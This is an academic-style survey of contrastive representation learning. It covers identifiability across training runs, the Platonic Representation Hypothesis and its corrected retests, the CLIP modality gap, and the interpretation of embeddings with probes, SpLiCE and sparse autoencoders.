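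Adding data about a missing feature can fail to help a model learn it. In *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume*, Tonmoy (2026) attached an audio encoder to a frozen image-text embedding model with two billion parameters. After Tonmoy added recordings of single words and read speech to the training data, accuracy at recognising spoken keywords rose from 13.3% to 89.4%, but accuracy at recognising a speaker's emotion fell from 34.8% to 21.1%.

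He then fine-tuned the model on 29,428 clips whose captions all named an emotion or a vocal sound such as laughter. Accuracy on emotion stayed at 21%. Fine-tuning on CREMA-D, which has only 7,442 clips, raised it to 50.8%. In CREMA-D, 91 actors speak the same twelve sentences in six emotions, so the words give little help in matching a clip to its caption and the encoder has to use the tone of voice. In the larger set, a caption might mention a man yelling near some ducks, and the sound of the ducks is enough to identify the clip.

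The comparison is partly confounded because the emotion test also uses acted speech, as CREMA-D does. Tonmoy's stronger evidence comes from training on the larger set's audio with the captions changed so that they differed only in emotion. Accuracy on emotion then rose by an average of 8.9 points over three runs. It also rose on speech that wasn't acted, though by less. Putting clips of similar scenes in the same batch had no such effect, perhaps because the model also draws negatives from stored captions from outside the batch.

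Image-text training shows signs of the same problem. *SuperCLIP* (2025) reports that raising the share of long, detailed captions in CLIP's training data tends to make the model worse, and that adding a classification task helps it use those captions better. One possible explanation is that the encoder can ignore details it doesn't need to find the right caption. Another is that the usual tests use short prompts, which are unlike long captions. This evidence is less direct than the evidence from the planted-digit experiments, because this experiment doesn't isolate a single feature. Still, neither larger datasets nor richer captions seem to have removed the competition between features that Chen, Luo and Li described in 2020.

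Making the negatives harder to separate can also bring unwanted features into the embedding. In radiology, many scans show the same finding and have nearly interchangeable reports, but CLIP's loss treats every report except the scan's own as a negative. *Rethinking Contrastive Targets in Radiology Language-Image Pretraining* (2026) argues that, once the encoders have learned the clinical content, only incidental details can lower the loss further: wording and sentence order in the reports, and border markers, medical devices and printed text in the scans. The encoders then use these details to separate scans with the same finding, much as the audio encoder learned tone of voice when the words no longer helped. If scans of one disease form two clusters in such a model, the cause may be a marker on the film rather than two forms of the disease.

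## Comparisons between separately trained encoders and between images and text

Since researchers can't check embeddings of photographs against the true latent factors, they often compare trained encoders with each other. If two encoders arrange the same inputs the same way, the arrangement isn't an accident of one training run, but it may still come from something the encoders share, such as their training data, pairing rule or architecture.

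### Two runs of the same method

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, worked out a condition under which two runs must agree. Their theorem covers every model that picks the right candidate $y$ for an input $x$ from a set $S$ with probabilities of the form

$$p(y \mid x, S) = \frac{\exp(f(x)^{\top}g(y))}{\sum_{y' \in S}\exp(f(x)^{\top}g(y'))}$$

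where $f$ and $g$ each output $M$ numbers. InfoNCE has this form once $f$ absorbs the temperature, and so do ordinary classifiers and language models that predict the next word.

Suppose a second model, with functions $f'$ and $g'$, gives every candidate the same probability as the first. The two models then also agree on the ratio between the probabilities of any two candidates $y_A$ and $y_B$. The denominators cancel in this ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

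$$(g(y_A)-g(y_B))^{\top}f(x) = (g'(y_A)-g'(y_B))^{\top}f'(x)$$

Each pair of candidates gives one such equation. For $M$ pairs, the difference vectors form the columns of two matrices, $L$ for the first model and $L'$ for the second. If both matrices are invertible, then $f'(x) = Af(x)$, where $A = (L'^{\top})^{-1}L^{\top}$ is the same for every input. A classifier needs at least $M+1$ classes to give $M$ independent differences.

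The proof makes no assumption about how latent factors produced the data, so it can't show how either embedding relates to them. It does guarantee that every linear probe on the second embedding has an equivalent on the first, because a probe with weights $w$ computes $w^{\top}Af(x)$, which is linear in $f(x)$. Distances can differ between the two embeddings because $A$ can stretch some directions and squeeze others, so an input's nearest neighbours can also change.

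Scaling the embeddings to length 1 removes most of this freedom, because a map that stretches some direction will usually change the length of some embedding. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (2026) proves that $A$ must preserve all angles and distances if the image embeddings point in enough different directions. With 512 coordinates, this condition requires at least 131,328 images.

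Roeder and colleagues tested their theorem on contrastive encoders trained to match patches from the top half of CIFAR-10 images with patches from the bottom half. They compared embeddings from different runs using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of each embedding's coordinates that correlate most strongly with each other. The average correlation is 1 if an invertible linear map connects the two embeddings. It rose during training and was higher with more training data and with wider networks.

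### When two models are only nearly equal

Real runs never give exactly equal probabilities. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved that even nearly equal probabilities do not guarantee similar embeddings. They measured the difference between two models by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio of the first model's probability to the second's, weighting each candidate by its probability under the first model.

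Unlikely candidates explain this. If one model gives a wrong candidate a probability of $10^{-4}$ and another gives it $10^{-8}$, the KL divergence changes by less than 0.001 because the candidate has so little weight. But the equations in the linear theorem weight the log ratios of all candidates equally, and this candidate's log ratio differs by 9.2 between the two models.

The construction starts with a model whose inputs form clusters, each around the vector of its correct label. A second model has the same clusters and label vectors in different places, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Yet as the label vectors get longer, both models assign nearly all the probability to the correct label, so the difference between their outputs approaches zero. In a simulation, increasing the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence between the outputs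 from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the two models never rose above 0.001.

A low temperature has the same effect as long vectors, because both scale up every exponent. CLIP's temperature ends up at 0.01, so its exponents can range from −100 to 100. Contrastive encoders therefore train at temperatures where the guarantee is weakest.

Nielsen and colleagues also found such rearrangements in trained networks. They trained classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings on CIFAR-10. Trucks and cars were neighbours in every run, but in one run the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. These two runs had test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but their average canonical correlation was only 0.55. This is evidence that equally good models can have different embeddings. It doesn't show that models with nearly identical predictions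 do, because the KL divergence between these two was about 1.1. Swaps may also be more common in two dimensions than in larger spaces, because clusters arranged around a point in two dimensions have only two neighbours each.

Nielsen and colleagues defined a stricter measure of closeness, a distance that compares log probabilities across inputs and labels, and proved that if it is at most $\epsilon$, the dissimilarity of the embeddings is at most $2M\epsilon$. For the CIFAR-10 pair, the distance was about 1.55 and $M$ was 2, which gives a bound of 6.2. This bound is uninformative because dissimilarity cannot exceed 1. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) proves a similar bound using the exponents. It also describes a consequence for distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities by KL divergence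 can reproduce its predictions and still lose concepts that a linear probe could find in the teacher. Students trained to match the exponents kept more of these concepts.

### Consistency across runs as evidence

*Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) separates two properties that researchers often treat as one. An embedding is statistically identifiable if retraining always gives the same embedding, up to a simple map such as a rotation and perhaps a small error. It is structurally identifiable if it matches latent factors in the process that generated the data. Roeder and colleagues proved a result about statistical identifiability. Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem also establishes structural identifiability, but Nelson and colleagues point out that nobody can check its assumption about positive pairs without already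 knowing the factors.

Consistency across runs is direct evidence only for the statistical kind. Every run on the cat photographs may learn the same mixture of fur, lamplight and camera settings, and the runs will then agree perfectly on a direction that doesn't represent fur colour alone. Biologists face this problem with batch effects, technical differences between experiments that leave a stable trace in the images. A second encoder trained on the same images can reproduce that trace as faithfully as the biology. Nelson and colleagues separated the two by applying linear ICA to the embeddings of a masked autoencoder (not a contrastive model) trained on cell microscopy images. Their theory justifies this step only with a further assumption about how the data arose.

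Disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. If the embeddings from two runs differ by more than a rotation or reflection, at most one of them can be a rotated or reflected copy of the true factors. If a cluster appears in only one of the runs, the data and the loss didn't determine it.

Comparing runs also reveals only the effects of what differs between them. Two encoders that differ only in their random starting weights share any bias that comes from the augmentations. In Robinson and colleagues' experiments, changing the temperature was enough to shift what the encoder captured from colour to shape and texture, and repeated runs at one temperature might never have revealed this. Stronger tests therefore also vary the augmentations, temperature and architecture. The same limitation applies to the consistency scores reported for CEBRA, a contrastive method for recordings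 of brain activity.

The linear theorem applies to the vectors that enter the loss. In SimCLR these are $z$, but people usually interpret $h$, the layer before the projection head. Nelson and colleagues extend the guarantee to earlier layers, with an error that grows as the later layers distort distances more. SimCLR's projection head discards so much information that it must distort some distances severely, so agreement between two runs at $z$ is weak evidence of agreement at $h$.

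### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) made the much broader proposal that networks with different architectures and objectives, trained on different data and even different kinds of data, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. In this account, an image and its caption are two measurements of the same events in the world. They argued that larger models trained on more tasks capture more about those events, so their embeddings become more alike. The name comes from Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects.

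Their measure counts shared neighbours. For each of $n$ inputs, find the $k$ nearest neighbours in one space, $N_k(i)$, and in the other, $N'_k(i)$. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap N'_k(i)|}{k}$$

A photograph scores 0.3 if three of its ten nearest neighbours in one embedding space are also among its ten nearest in the other. To compare a vision model with a language model, Huh and colleagues took captioned images from Wikipedia, found each image's nearest neighbours among the images and each caption's among the captions, and counted the matches. The method never compares an image vector with a text vector, so the models don't need a shared space.

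Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a range of later tasks resembled each other more than the weak ones did. Language models that were better at predicting text had neighbours that more closely matched those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. CLIP's image encoders, which learned from captions, matched the language models better than other vision models did, but lost some of this advantage when fine-tuned to classify ImageNet photographs. Language models that better matched DINOv2, a vision model, also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

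Contrastive learning enters the argument through its optimum. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which rejects the hypothesis, describes its proposed endpoint as an embedding whose inner products equal

$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)P(b)}$$

for events $a$ and $b$. This is the log ratio that InfoNCE fits, with co-occurring events as the positive pairs. If every event produced exactly one image and exactly one caption, two images would turn up together as often as their captions did. The ratios would be equal, and ideal encoders for images and text would have the same similarities, apart from the temperature and an added constant.

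Real images and captions don't correspond one to one. Huh and colleagues note that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, and that such differences may limit convergence. The ratio also depends on how pairs are chosen. For SimCLR, it measures how often two crops come from the same photograph rather than how often events in the world occur together.

Trained encoders can differ even where the ideal ones would agree. InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss fit the same ratio on different scales, so their ideal similarities should rank the same pairs in the same order. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) compared networks trained with the two losses on CIFAR-5m, a large set of small images, and found that distances differed in order as well as size. Fitting an order-preserving curve between the two sets of similarities, instead of a straight line, reduced the error by a median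 of only 11%. The shared optimum is therefore a weak explanation for agreement between real models.

### Retests with better baselines

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that larger models can look more alike purely by chance. Many measures of similarity start from the covariances between the coordinates of one embedding and those of the other. For unrelated embeddings these covariances average zero, but their squares don't. If the embeddings have $d_x$ and $d_y$ uncorrelated coordinates of variance 1, the squares add up on average to

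$$\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

Centred kernel alignment, a common measure built on these squares, gives two unrelated embeddings of width $d$ a score of roughly $d/n$ on $n$ inputs when $n$ is much larger than $d$. On 10,000 inputs, widening both embeddings from 100 to 1,000 coordinates would raise this chance score from about 0.01 to nearly 0.1. Width affects the shared-neighbour measure much less, because its chance score is $k/(n-1)$ at any width, where $k$ is the number of neighbours compared for each input.

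Depth inflates the scores in a different way. Researchers rarely know which layers to compare, so they often try every pair and report the best match. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will tend to be higher than the highest of 144.

The remedy is a shuffle control, which repeats the analysis after randomly re-pairing the two sets of embeddings, so that each image is matched with another image's caption. Any similarity that remains comes from the method. Gröger and colleagues repeat the shuffle many times, take a high percentile of the resulting scores as the new zero, and rescale the real score so that the maximum is still 1. If the original analysis reported the score for the best pair of layers, they also use the best pair's score from each shuffle.

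After this correction, the convergence between vision and language models largely disappeared for measures of global structure. The overlap between their nearest neighbours remained significantly above chance, but the distances to those neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are near which. Much of Huh and colleagues' evidence still holds, since they relied mainly on shared neighbours, but it does not justify inferring that a map of one model's whole space would also fit another's. For example, two models may both place huskies near wolves but differ in how far they place either from cats.

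*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports that the link between a model's performance and its similarity to other models appears only with the nearest-neighbour measure.

Even robust agreement between models doesn't establish what their embeddings represent. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem from the philosophy of mind. If cats produce the same internal state as foxes seen at dusk, similarity scores can't settle whether that state stands for cats or for either animal, since two models that confuse the animals in the same way will still agree. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* objects that representations can't converge to the probability distribution over events, because that distribution is not itself a representation. The models may also resemble each other because their training data do. People choose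 what to photograph and write about, so the structure the models share could reflect those choices as well as facts about the world.

### The modality gap

Because CLIP's loss compares images directly with texts, one might expect their embeddings to mix completely. They don't. The modality gap is the difference between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding,

$$\Delta = \mu_{\text{image}} - \mu_{\text{text}}$$

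and its length measures how far apart the two groups lie.

A gap of this kind can cost nothing. Take image embeddings $u$ and text embeddings $v$ that are perfectly mixed, and add one coordinate, equal to $h$ for every image and $-h$ for every text. Then shrink the other coordinates by $\sqrt{1-h^2}$ to keep each vector at length 1. The distance between the means is now $2h$, and every cosine between an image and a text changes from $u^{\top}v$ to

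$$(1-h^2)\,u^{\top}v - h^2$$

The constant $-h^2$ does not affect InfoNCE, and multiplying the temperature by $1-h^2$ cancels the shrinking, so every probability, and therefore the loss, stays exactly the same. This explains why training may leave a gap in place, but not why a gap forms.

Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, recount Liang and colleagues' 2022 explanation of the modality gap. An untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and two untrained networks have different cones, so the gap exists before training starts. The loss then fails to close it. When Liang and colleagues moved the image and text embeddings towards each other, the loss rose only if some pairs were mismatched and the temperature was low.

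Mager and colleagues then removed the initial difference by giving two separate encoders the same starting weights, so that their embeddings coincided at first. They trained the encoders on altered copies of the same handwritten digits. At a temperature of 0.01, the embeddings separated immediately and ended 0.75 apart, and a linear probe identified which encoder had produced a vector with 100% accuracy. At temperatures of about 0.09 and above, the distance was roughly 0.07 and the probe did no better than chance. A gap can therefore arise even when both encoders start from the same weights and receive the same kind of data.

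Their explanation concerns the pairs that the encoders get wrong. At a low temperature, an anchor that is more similar to its closest negative than to its positive adds roughly the difference between the two similarities, divided by the temperature, to the loss. If the negative's similarity is 0.65, the positive's is 0.60 and the temperature is 0.01, the anchor adds about 5. Halving the differences among all similarities cuts this to 2.5, and barely raises the loss for anchors that are much more similar to their positive than to any negative. Training can therefore reduce the loss by making the similarities more nearly equal. This explains the narrow range of cosines better than the gap itself, since the cosines would also be nearly equal if all images and texts sat in one tight cluster. To explain the gap, the argument must also assume that the negatives push the two groups apart.

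Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning*, derive such a push from the loss. Write $\rho_I$ and $\rho_T$ for the densities of image and text embeddings on the sphere. With many negatives and a low temperature, the term that spreads the embeddings of a single encoder becomes the average of $\log\rho$ over its own embeddings, which is lowest when they are evenly spread. With two encoders, the negatives for an image are texts, so the term for images averages $\log\rho_T$ instead:

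$$\int \rho_I\log\rho_T = \int\rho_I\log\rho_I - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\rho_I\,\|\,\rho_T)$$

The first part on the right still favours an even spread. The second is a negated KL divergence, so the loss falls as the two densities become more different. The term for texts contains the reverse divergence. Only the attraction within matched pairs opposes this repulsion between the groups.

The balance between attraction and repulsion depends on how closely the best position for an image given its captions matches the best position for a caption given its images. These can differ because a caption can suit many photographs and a photograph can have many captions. Cai and colleagues conclude only that repulsion can sustain a gap. Their equilibrium analysis also assumes that the attractive forces stay fixed as the embeddings move, whereas in real training these forces change.

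They tested the role of the pairing on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, by replacing some captions with those of other images that shared at least one object category. The more captions they replaced, the larger the gap became and the worse the models were at matching images with captions. However, pretrained CLIP-style models with similar matching accuracy had quite different gaps.

All three accounts attribute the gap's persistence to the contrastive loss, and two of them specifically to the fact that the loss compares images only with texts. They differ over what else is needed. Liang and colleagues start from the initial cones, but the digit experiment shows that these are unnecessary. Cai and colleagues emphasise differences between the two directions of pairing, but the digit encoders had none by design. The role of temperature is also unclear. In the energy that Cai and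 colleagues derive, attraction gains weight as the temperature falls, so repulsion alone doesn't explain why the digit encoders separated only at low temperatures. The missing element may be pairs that the encoders can't match correctly, as Mager and colleagues' work and Liang and colleagues' results with mismatched pairs both suggest.

If the problem comes from drawing negatives only from the other modality, adding negatives from the same modality should help, because if the two modalities drifted apart, an anchor would be closer to these added negatives than to its positive. Mager and colleagues tested this change, which they call xNCE, by fine-tuning CLIP on COCO. The table gives their results, with the share of same-modality negatives in brackets.

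| Training | Distance between means | Probe for modality (%) | Right caption ranked first (%) | ImageNet accuracy without training on it (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE, temperature near 0.01 | 0.88 | 99.98 | 75.8 | 51.9 |
| InfoNCE, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 50.1 | 49.7 | 15.5 |
| xNCE (1%) | 0.12 | 74.3 | 75.8 | 54.0 |
| xNCE (50%) | 0.05 | 54.0 | 75.2 | 46.3 |

A little mixing removed most of the gap and slightly improved the labelling of ImageNet photographs, while raising the temperature removed even more of the gap but ruined the labelling. Yet linear probes identified the objects in an image far better with the high-temperature model than with any other, reaching an average precision of 70% against 18% for ordinary InfoNCE. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to how good an embedding is, and the embedding that is easiest to probe can be the worst for matching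 images with text.

### Describing image embeddings with text vectors

People often interpret a CLIP image embedding by embedding a list of words or phrases and finding the closest ones. The gap between image and text embeddings has little effect on this ranking. In the construction with the extra coordinate, every phrase's similarity to the image drops by the same $h^2$ and the differences between phrases shrink by the same factor, so their order doesn't change. This is why CLIP can label photographs despite the gap.

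The cosines are harder to interpret. Let $h = 0.44$, which gives the distance of 0.88 in the table. If a caption would have a cosine of 1 with its image without the gap, the gap lowers it to 0.61. The cosine between an image and an unrelated caption drops from 0 to −0.19, while the cosine between two unrelated images rises from 0 to 0.19. Image-image and image-text cosines are therefore on different scales, and a cosine of 0.2 with the word "dog" doesn't mean that an image is only slightly doglike.

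The extra coordinate causes a more serious problem for rewriting an image embedding as a weighted sum of text vectors. Every text has −0.44 on that coordinate and the image has +0.44. A sum with only positive weights is always negative there, so it can't reproduce the image however many phrases the list contains. Negative weights can flip the sign, but the description may then include "not a bicycle" for a photograph that has nothing to do with bicycles.

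Subtracting the mean image embedding from every image embedding, and the mean text embedding from every text embedding, removes a constant gap between the two groups. Comparing differences also removes it, as when the change between two photographs of a car in different colours is compared with the change between "a red car" and "a blue car". Neither step makes the two groups identical in shape. If captions never mention the camera's angle but the image encoder represents it, no combination of captions will describe that part of the embedding well, and a fitted description may express it in unrelated words. A sparse autoencoder trained on the image embeddings learns its dictionary without using the text encoder, though different runs can produce different dictionaries.

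## Probes, concept dictionaries and sparse autoencoders

The directions in a trained embedding space have no names, so interpreting them means working out which ones correspond to concepts such as "dog" or "red". Methods differ in how much a person must supply. A probe needs labelled examples of one concept, and SpLiCE needs a list of words. A sparse autoencoder needs only the embeddings, though someone still has to name the features it finds. Methods that need less input can find concepts nobody thought to look for, but it is harder to tell whether those concepts are in the embedding or are artifacts of the method.

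### Nearest neighbours and two-dimensional maps

The simplest method is to choose an image and list the images whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to its own. The list doesn't show which shared property makes the embeddings similar. If the nearest neighbours of a husky in snow are all huskies in snow, the encoder may be matching the breed, the snow or both. One can test this by adding a husky on a beach and a poodle in snow to the collection and checking which ranks higher.

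A two-dimensional map shows many embeddings at once. The popular method t-SNE turns the distances in the embedding space into probabilities $p_{ij}$, which are high for close neighbours, and turns the distances on the map into probabilities $q_{ij}$. It then moves the points on the map to minimise

$$\sum_{i\neq j} p_{ij}\log\frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

Close neighbours have a large $p_{ij}$, so placing them far apart on the map adds a lot to the loss. Dissimilar inputs have a $p_{ij}$ near zero, so the loss barely depends on whether they end up far apart or very far apart. The distances between clusters on the map are therefore a poor guide to how dissimilar the clusters are. Cluster sizes are also a poor guide to how spread out the inputs are, because t-SNE sets the scale of distance separately for each point, which makes dense and scattered groups look alike.

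Some distortion is unavoidable with any method. If an encoder places four classes at equal distances from each other, a flat map can't preserve those distances, because at most three points in a plane can be equidistant. The map might instead put the classes at the corners of a square, where opposite classes would look 41% farther apart than neighbouring ones. A pattern on a map is therefore best treated as a hypothesis and checked by computing similarities in the full space.

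### Concept directions

Someone with a concept in mind can look for a direction that tracks it. One way is to train a linear probe on images with and without the concept and take its weight vector. Another is to subtract the mean embedding of the images without the concept from the mean embedding of those with it. In CLIP, one can also subtract the text embedding of "a white cat" from that of "a black cat", which requires no labelled images.

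These methods can give different directions for the same concept. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate for how dark a cat's fur is and another for how dim the lighting is. In one collection, photographs of black cats average 1 unit higher than photographs of white cats on the fur coordinate and 0.8 higher on the lighting coordinate. The difference of means is $(1, 0.8)$, which points 39° away from the fur axis. Suppose also that, within each group, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 0.25 for fur and 4 for lighting. The best linear probe then divides each coordinate's difference in means by that coordinate's variance, which gives $(4, 0.2)$, only 3° from the fur axis.

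However, the probe isn't always closer to the intended concept. If the two variances were swapped, its direction would be $(0.25, 3.2)$, almost exactly the lighting axis. It would still predict coat colour well on photographs from the same collection, but anyone who applied it to new photographs would be measuring lighting instead.

### SpLiCE

SpLiCE (sparse linear concept embeddings) describes an embedding using multiple concepts. It embeds each word in a long list with CLIP's text encoder, then approximates the embedding as a weighted sum of a few of the word vectors, with no negative weights.

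The method first subtracts the mean embedding from every vector (for an image, the mean image embedding), because otherwise the direction that the embeddings share would dominate the fit. After rescaling every vector to length 1, let $z$ be the embedding and let the columns of $C$ be the word vectors. The weights $w$ are the solution of

$$\min_{w\ge 0}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\|Cw-z\|^2+\lambda\sum_j w_j$$

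The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. A larger $\lambda$ sets more of the weights to exactly zero.

In a two-dimensional example, let "dog" be $(1,0)$, "grass" be $(0,1)$ and an image be $(0.8, 0.6)$. Because the two word vectors are perpendicular, each word's weight is its inner product with the image minus $\lambda$, or zero if that is negative. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the description is 0.7 "dog" plus 0.5 "grass". With $\lambda = 0.65$, the weight on "dog" falls to 0.15 and the weight on "grass" to zero.

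If the word "park" is added to the list with the vector $(0.8, 0.6)$, the best solution at $\lambda = 0.1$ is 0.9 "park" and nothing else, with a loss of 0.095, compared with 0.13 for "dog" and "grass". The image hasn't changed, but its description no longer includes "dog". If the list also contained "parks" with the same vector, any split of the 0.9 between the two words would give the same loss. A word's absence from the description is therefore weak evidence that the concept is absent from the embedding.

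Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), in *What Does Prompt Learning Change?*, found these problems in practice. They applied SpLiCE to CLIP's text embeddings of class names such as "Annual Crop Land", with a dictionary of the 10,000 most frequent words in a large set of captions. They compared the embeddings before and after prompt learning, which replaces the words "A photo of a" with vectors fitted to labelled images. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the reconstructions of the learned prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.98 to the originals, but each used about 450 words, of which a figure would normally show only ten.

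High similarity is also less impressive than it looks. If a sum of dictionary vectors with non-negative weights can reproduce an embedding, it needs at most as many vectors as the embedding has coordinates (1,024 for this version of CLIP), whatever the words mean. A useful control would replace the word vectors with random ones and count how many it takes to reach the same similarity.

On average, only 1.6 of the ten highest-weighted words stayed in the top ten after prompt learning. For "Annual Crop Land", a class of satellite images, "farmland" and "crops" dropped below rank 100, while "defend" and "baseman" rose into the top ten. The new prompts raised accuracy on this dataset by 60 percentage points, but those words don't show why. Kamiya and colleagues note that the dictionary may lack terms for satellite images, and that similar words can replace one another in the solution. The changes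 in the word lists therefore reflect both changes in the prompts and instability in the method.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its dictionary from the embeddings instead of taking it from a list of words. For an embedding $v$, it computes a vector $a$ of feature activations and then a reconstruction $\hat v$:

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(v-b)+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}\,a+b$$

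ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a dictionary vector, and its feature's activation determines how much of it goes into the sum. Training adjusts both weight matrices and both bias vectors, $b$ and $b_{\text{enc}}$, to minimise

$$\|v-\hat v\|^2+\lambda\sum_j a_j$$

Many versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ largest activations. Apart from the biases, the objective is close to SpLiCE's, but the dictionary is learned and its entries have no names.

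The dictionary usually has many more vectors than the embedding has coordinates. The reason is superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has dimensions if few of them occur together. For example, a two-dimensional embedding can represent three concepts by placing photographs of dogs at 0°, boats at 120° and chairs at 240° on the unit circle. An SAE with one dictionary vector in each of these directions computes each activation by taking the vector's inner product with the embedding and applying ReLU. For a dog, the inner products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and the SAE reconstructs the embedding exactly from the dog vector.

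Reconstruction errors appear when concepts occur together. Suppose a dog in a boat is embedded as the sum of the dog and boat vectors, which lies at 60° and also has length 1. Its inner products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the reconstruction has the right direction but only half the length. With $\lambda=0.1$, the loss is 0.25 from the reconstruction error plus 0.1 from the penalty on activations.

A larger SAE can do better by adding a fourth dictionary vector at 60°. If the encoder doubles every inner product and subtracts 1 before applying ReLU, exactly one feature is active for each of the four kinds of photograph, every reconstruction is perfect, and the loss is 0.1. Even perfectly reconstructing the new photograph from the "dog" and "boat" features would give a loss of 0.2, because two features would be active. Training therefore favours a separate "dog in a boat" feature, and the "dog"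 feature no longer responds to dogs in boats. Someone looking at the images that activate the "dog" feature would see only dogs and might conclude that it detects all dogs.

### Tests of sparse autoencoders on vision encoders

People usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most strongly, but a label that fits those images may not fit images that activate it less. For example, a feature might respond strongly to huskies and weakly to anything with snow. A better test of a label is whether someone who knows only the label can predict the feature's activations on new images.

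In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) automated this test. They used three collections of photographs and trained three types of SAE on image patches from three encoders. Of these encoders, only SigLIP learned by contrasting images with text. A captioning model described each cell of a 4-by-4 grid laid over each image. A language model then read the captions and activations for five strongly activating images and proposed a concept. Given only the concept and new captions, it predicted the activations for five other strongly activating images and five random ones. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activations.

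All 27 combinations reconstructed the embeddings well, with an $R^2$ between 0.89 and 0.99, but their average prediction scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. For SigLIP, SAEs that kept a fixed number of the largest activations had an $R^2$ of at least 0.97 and scores between 0.06 and 0.15. Good reconstruction therefore does not mean that people can understand the features. In one configuration, the score fell from 0.35 to −0.01 when Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, so the predictions depended on what the patches showed.

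Not every low score is evidence against the SAEs, because a caption can omit the detail that a feature detects. There is also little evidence that the scores match human judgement. In a survey, the language model's scores for individual images correlated with those of human participants at 0.62, but the survey covered only two features and 14 usable images, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to 0.87. A label that is wrong for moderately activating images can also still score well, because the test images are either strongly activating or random.

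Another measure, the monosemanticity score, needs no labels. It measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to each other, giving more weight to those that activate it strongly. According to Chiaburu and colleagues, Pach and colleagues obtained scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.6 for SAEs trained on whole-image embeddings. Chiaburu and colleagues' own SAEs, trained on patches, scored between 0.0004 and 0.106. These scores didn't correlate with the prediction scores. For every encoder and collection, they were highest for the type of SAE with the largest number of active features and lowest for the type with the smallest. We would expect the opposite if sparsity made features purer, so the score may partly reflect how often a feature is active.

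Similarity scores also need a random baseline, because any two photographs have something in common. *Sparse CLIP* (Qin, Venhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a related measure called Clarity, the average cosine similarity between all the images that activate a feature, as measured by OpenAI's CLIP. Two published SAEs for CLIP scored 0.519 and 0.521 on ImageNet, compared with a baseline of 0.485 for the whole dataset. The images that activated a typical feature were therefore only slightly more alike than ImageNet photographs in general. Galleries of the strongest images make features look much more coherent because they leave out the weak activations, which Clarity counts in full. A further control would be to train an SAE on an untrained encoder and check how many of its features people can also name.

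In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) asked which concepts an SAE misses. They trained one with 65,536 features on a late layer of CLIP's image encoder, using ImageNet photographs. A labelling tool then gave each feature the best-fitting concept from a list. Of 1,197 visual concepts, 96.3% became the label of at least one feature. The share fell to 72.8% and 55.3% with two lists of concepts related to ImageNet, and to 28.0% with 20,000 common English words. These shares may be too high because the tool labels every feature even if no concept fits well, or too low because a concept can go unused when a synonym fits slightly better. Many common words also name nothing visible. Still, having far more features than concepts did not guarantee a feature for every concept.

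They also scored how well each feature fitted its label and how well it steered the output of a language model attached to the encoder. Only 18.84% of features were above average on both. If the two properties were unrelated, about 17% would be, so a feature's fit to its label barely predicted its influence on the output.

### Different dictionaries from the same data

Paulo and Belrose raise the most basic objection, which Chiaburu and colleagues cite among several critiques, that SAEs trained on the same data learn different features. This problem may be especially likely with contrastive embeddings. If the embeddings were spread perfectly evenly over the sphere, as the uniformity term favours, rotating the whole dictionary would not change the average loss, so the data would give no reason to prefer one set of features over a rotated version of it. Real embeddings form clusters that an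 SAE can find, but where they are spread almost evenly, the random starting weights may determine where the dictionary vectors end up.

One reply is that both dictionaries can be right. Photographs contain more concepts than any dictionary can hold, so two runs may find different real ones, just as two lists of words can both describe an image correctly. This argument defends individual features, though each still needs its own test against labelled images. It doesn't justify using a dictionary as an inventory of what the encoder represents. Researchers could also keep only the features that recur across runs, but two runs can agree on a feature that mixes fur colour with lighting.

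Defenders of SAEs also cite studies in which SAE features were easier to interpret than a network's original coordinates. For the final embedding of a contrastive encoder, those coordinates are a weak baseline because the loss gives them no meaning.

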